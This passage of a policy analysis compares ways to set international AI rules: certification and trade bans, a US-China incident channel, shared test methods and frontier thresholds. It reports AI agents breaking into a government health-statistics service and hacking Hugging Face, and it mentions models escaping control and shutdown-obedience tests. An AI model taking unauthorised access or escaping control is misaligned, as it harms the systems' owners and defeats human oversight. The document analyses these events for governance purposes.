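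Under the plan, member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each state writes those standards into law, and its regulator inspects domestic companies. The international body checks whether the law is adequate and whether the regulator enforces it, then decides whether to certify the state. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to those states.

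Trager and colleagues take civil aviation as one model. An international organisation audits governments' oversight of aviation safety, and a country can restrict airlines from places where it finds that oversight weak. This model is attractive for AI because foreign inspectors would mostly examine each country's regulator, so they would need access to fewer company secrets and states would keep control over their own inspections.

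It also does not require identical risk classes. South Korea could keep its one high-impact class and the EU could keep its longer list, provided both met the minimum for the most dangerous models. The members would still need a common threshold for identifying those models.

#### If large countries stay out

Trade restrictions persuade a country to join only if members buy enough of its exports. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year in profit from selling AI products abroad, and certification would cost it $1.5 billion in inspections and slower releases. If sales to members bring in 10% of those profits, exclusion costs the country $1 billion and it will stay out. At 20%, exclusion costs $2 billion and it will join. Each new member increases the profits that the remaining countries lose by staying out.

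A club of the six Paris signatories would be too small to put much pressure on the United States or China. A club that included the EU and either of them would be very hard for a medium-sized country to ignore, but it could also split the world into two blocs. China already has its own organisation of 29 countries, which could start certifying its members by a different standard.

A government that thinks advanced AI will determine which country is militarily dominant might accept heavy trade losses to stay ahead. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so such a government could also move its most dangerous work into a military programme.

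#### If a state develops AI in secret

Certification is a good way to find a careless regulator. If a regulator misses serious problems in 10% of its inspections, and the international body rechecks 30 of those inspections at random, the chance of finding at least one bad inspection is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

The same check would never find a secret project, because there would be no inspection file to sample. If the regulator is helping to hide the project, examining the regulator is almost useless. Members would need direct evidence from sources such as chip sales, electricity use and whistleblowers, and if a state were determined to hide a project, they might need audits at Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level. Restricting chip exports would help, but less against a country that has stockpiled chips or makes its own.

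#### If rich countries write the rules

Countries with frontier developers have most of the experts and would probably write most of the standards. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend. Clément Delangue, who runs the open-model platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents hacked his company in July, closed American models refused to help with the defence, so his staff used an open model from China.

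His example shows how a certification standard could go wrong by treating every open model as dangerous. Such a standard would take away a defence that poorer countries can afford and favour the companies that helped to write it. The example doesn't prove that open models are safer overall, since attackers can use them too.

One partial remedy is to make a country's duties depend on what it does. A state that trains no frontier models could qualify by controlling its data centres and reporting incidents, without building a large testing institute. The organisation could also pay for the testing capacity it requires. Voting is harder to resolve, because one vote per country would let states without AI companies outvote those with them, and weighting votes by AI capability would confirm the fears Pakistan expressed.

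#### If certification becomes a trade barrier

The import ban is the plan's main source of strength and also the part that is easiest to abuse. AI now helps to design, make or deliver a very wide range of goods. If engineers in an uncertified country used a local chatbot to write the software for a washing machine, a strict ban would cover the washing machine. Customs officers couldn't detect that the chatbot had been used, and governments would be tempted to enforce the ban only where it protected their own manufacturers. An exporter would probably also challenge the ban under World Trade Organization rules.

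A narrower ban would be more credible. Members could refuse market access to frontier models from uncertified states and stop selling those states the most advanced chips, while continuing to trade with them in ordinary goods. This would put less pressure on outsiders, but it would match the purpose of the agreement, and governments could defend it in a trade court without having to justify restrictions on unrelated goods.

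The plan is probably the best available for countries that broadly trust one another and want to bring in others. It can't do much in the hardest case, where two rivals each suspect the other's government of taking part in the deception.

### Incident categories

Incident categories are the easiest shared definitions to agree on, since the United States and China have both already accepted that they need a channel and would both gain from one. If an American model accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company, Washington will want Beijing to know it wasn't an attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides only have to acknowledge shared weaknesses to set up such a mechanism, and don't need strategic trust first. Bessent also wants protocols that give both sides a common view of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state attackers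 (信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

To share categories, countries must agree on what makes one incident more serious than another, as two events from 2026 show. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. The Hugging Face incident would probably rank as more serious if countries went by the amount of hacking, but the Australian one would rank higher if they went by whether a model had entered a foreign government's system, even though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A rule for the US-China channel could make any unauthorised entry into the other country's systems reportable, whatever the damage.

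The categories also need a reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act normally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, which would be far too long if the other government thought it was under attack.

The best reason not to expect much from the channel is that governments may not use it. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, even though the two countries had already set up direct lines. A government that sent an honest alert about an AI incident would also be telling a rival what an unreleased model can do. Governments may also lack the facts, because companies hold them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, calls the absence of companies from the plan a key gap.

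These are reasons to start with a small category and practise with it. A channel that reliably handles only one kind of incident is worth having, and it doesn't require the two governments to agree about any other risk class.

### Test methods

Agreeing on how to test a model is only slightly harder. A common method doesn't oblige a country to ban, license or slow anything, and government institutes have already run joint tests. Guterres, the Paris signatories and Bessent all want to compare evaluation methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States and China begin by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

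The most important tests are also the most sensitive. A good method for drawing out a model's hacking ability could be used, with little change, to hack with it. China may also suspect that American testers want to study its models. The United States has accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract knowledge from American models, which China denies. The two countries could start with tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown instruction or stays inside its test environment, since these reveal less about weapons.

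### Frontier thresholds

Whether governments can agree on a threshold depends mostly on what happens when a model crosses it. Under the September call, states would meet. A meeting commits them to little, so they might accept a rough figure for training compute and correct it later. They would find it much harder to accept a threshold that required a training run to stop.

The United States and China would also want the threshold in different places. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on an agreed test and the best Chinese model scores 90. A limit at 100 would stop American companies while letting Chinese ones catch up. Slow mandatory tests for every model above 80 would burden both, but might preserve the American lead. Bessent says American laboratories must keep that lead, and China objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, so neither side would treat the threshold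 as purely technical.

There is still a strong case that they could agree. If both governments believed that a model above some level might escape everyone's control, each would gain more from the other's restraint than it would lose by stopping. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries first ban something nobody would defend, such as using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's promises. That ban could lead to a threshold for help with such weapons, which would limit a specific danger without requiring countries to decide how capable AI may become.

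The case against shared classes being within reach is that governments have promised work on thresholds since 2024 but have published no common figure. Models have improved a great deal in that time, so the parties would need a way to change any agreed number quickly, without a new treaty.

### Classes for hiring, policing and other social uses

Common classes for social uses of AI are further off than they look, although the EU and South Korea already have similar lists. A group of like-minded countries could probably agree that software for ranking job applicants is high-risk. Such an agreement would save companies some work and give citizens of smaller countries a minimum level of protection that their own governments might not have designed.

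Policing is one area where shared classes are out of reach. A government that relies on live face recognition to watch its citizens won't accept a class that labels the practice unacceptable, as the EU's ban does. The disagreement is about how much power police should have, and better measurements won't settle it. If negotiators insisted on one list for all uses, they could spend years on this question and delay agreements on incidents and dangerous models.

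Governments have less need to agree on risk classes where most of the harm stays in the country that sets the rules and voters there can change those rules. Countries with similar values can adopt common classes, and the others can publish how their classes correspond and share measurements such as error rates.
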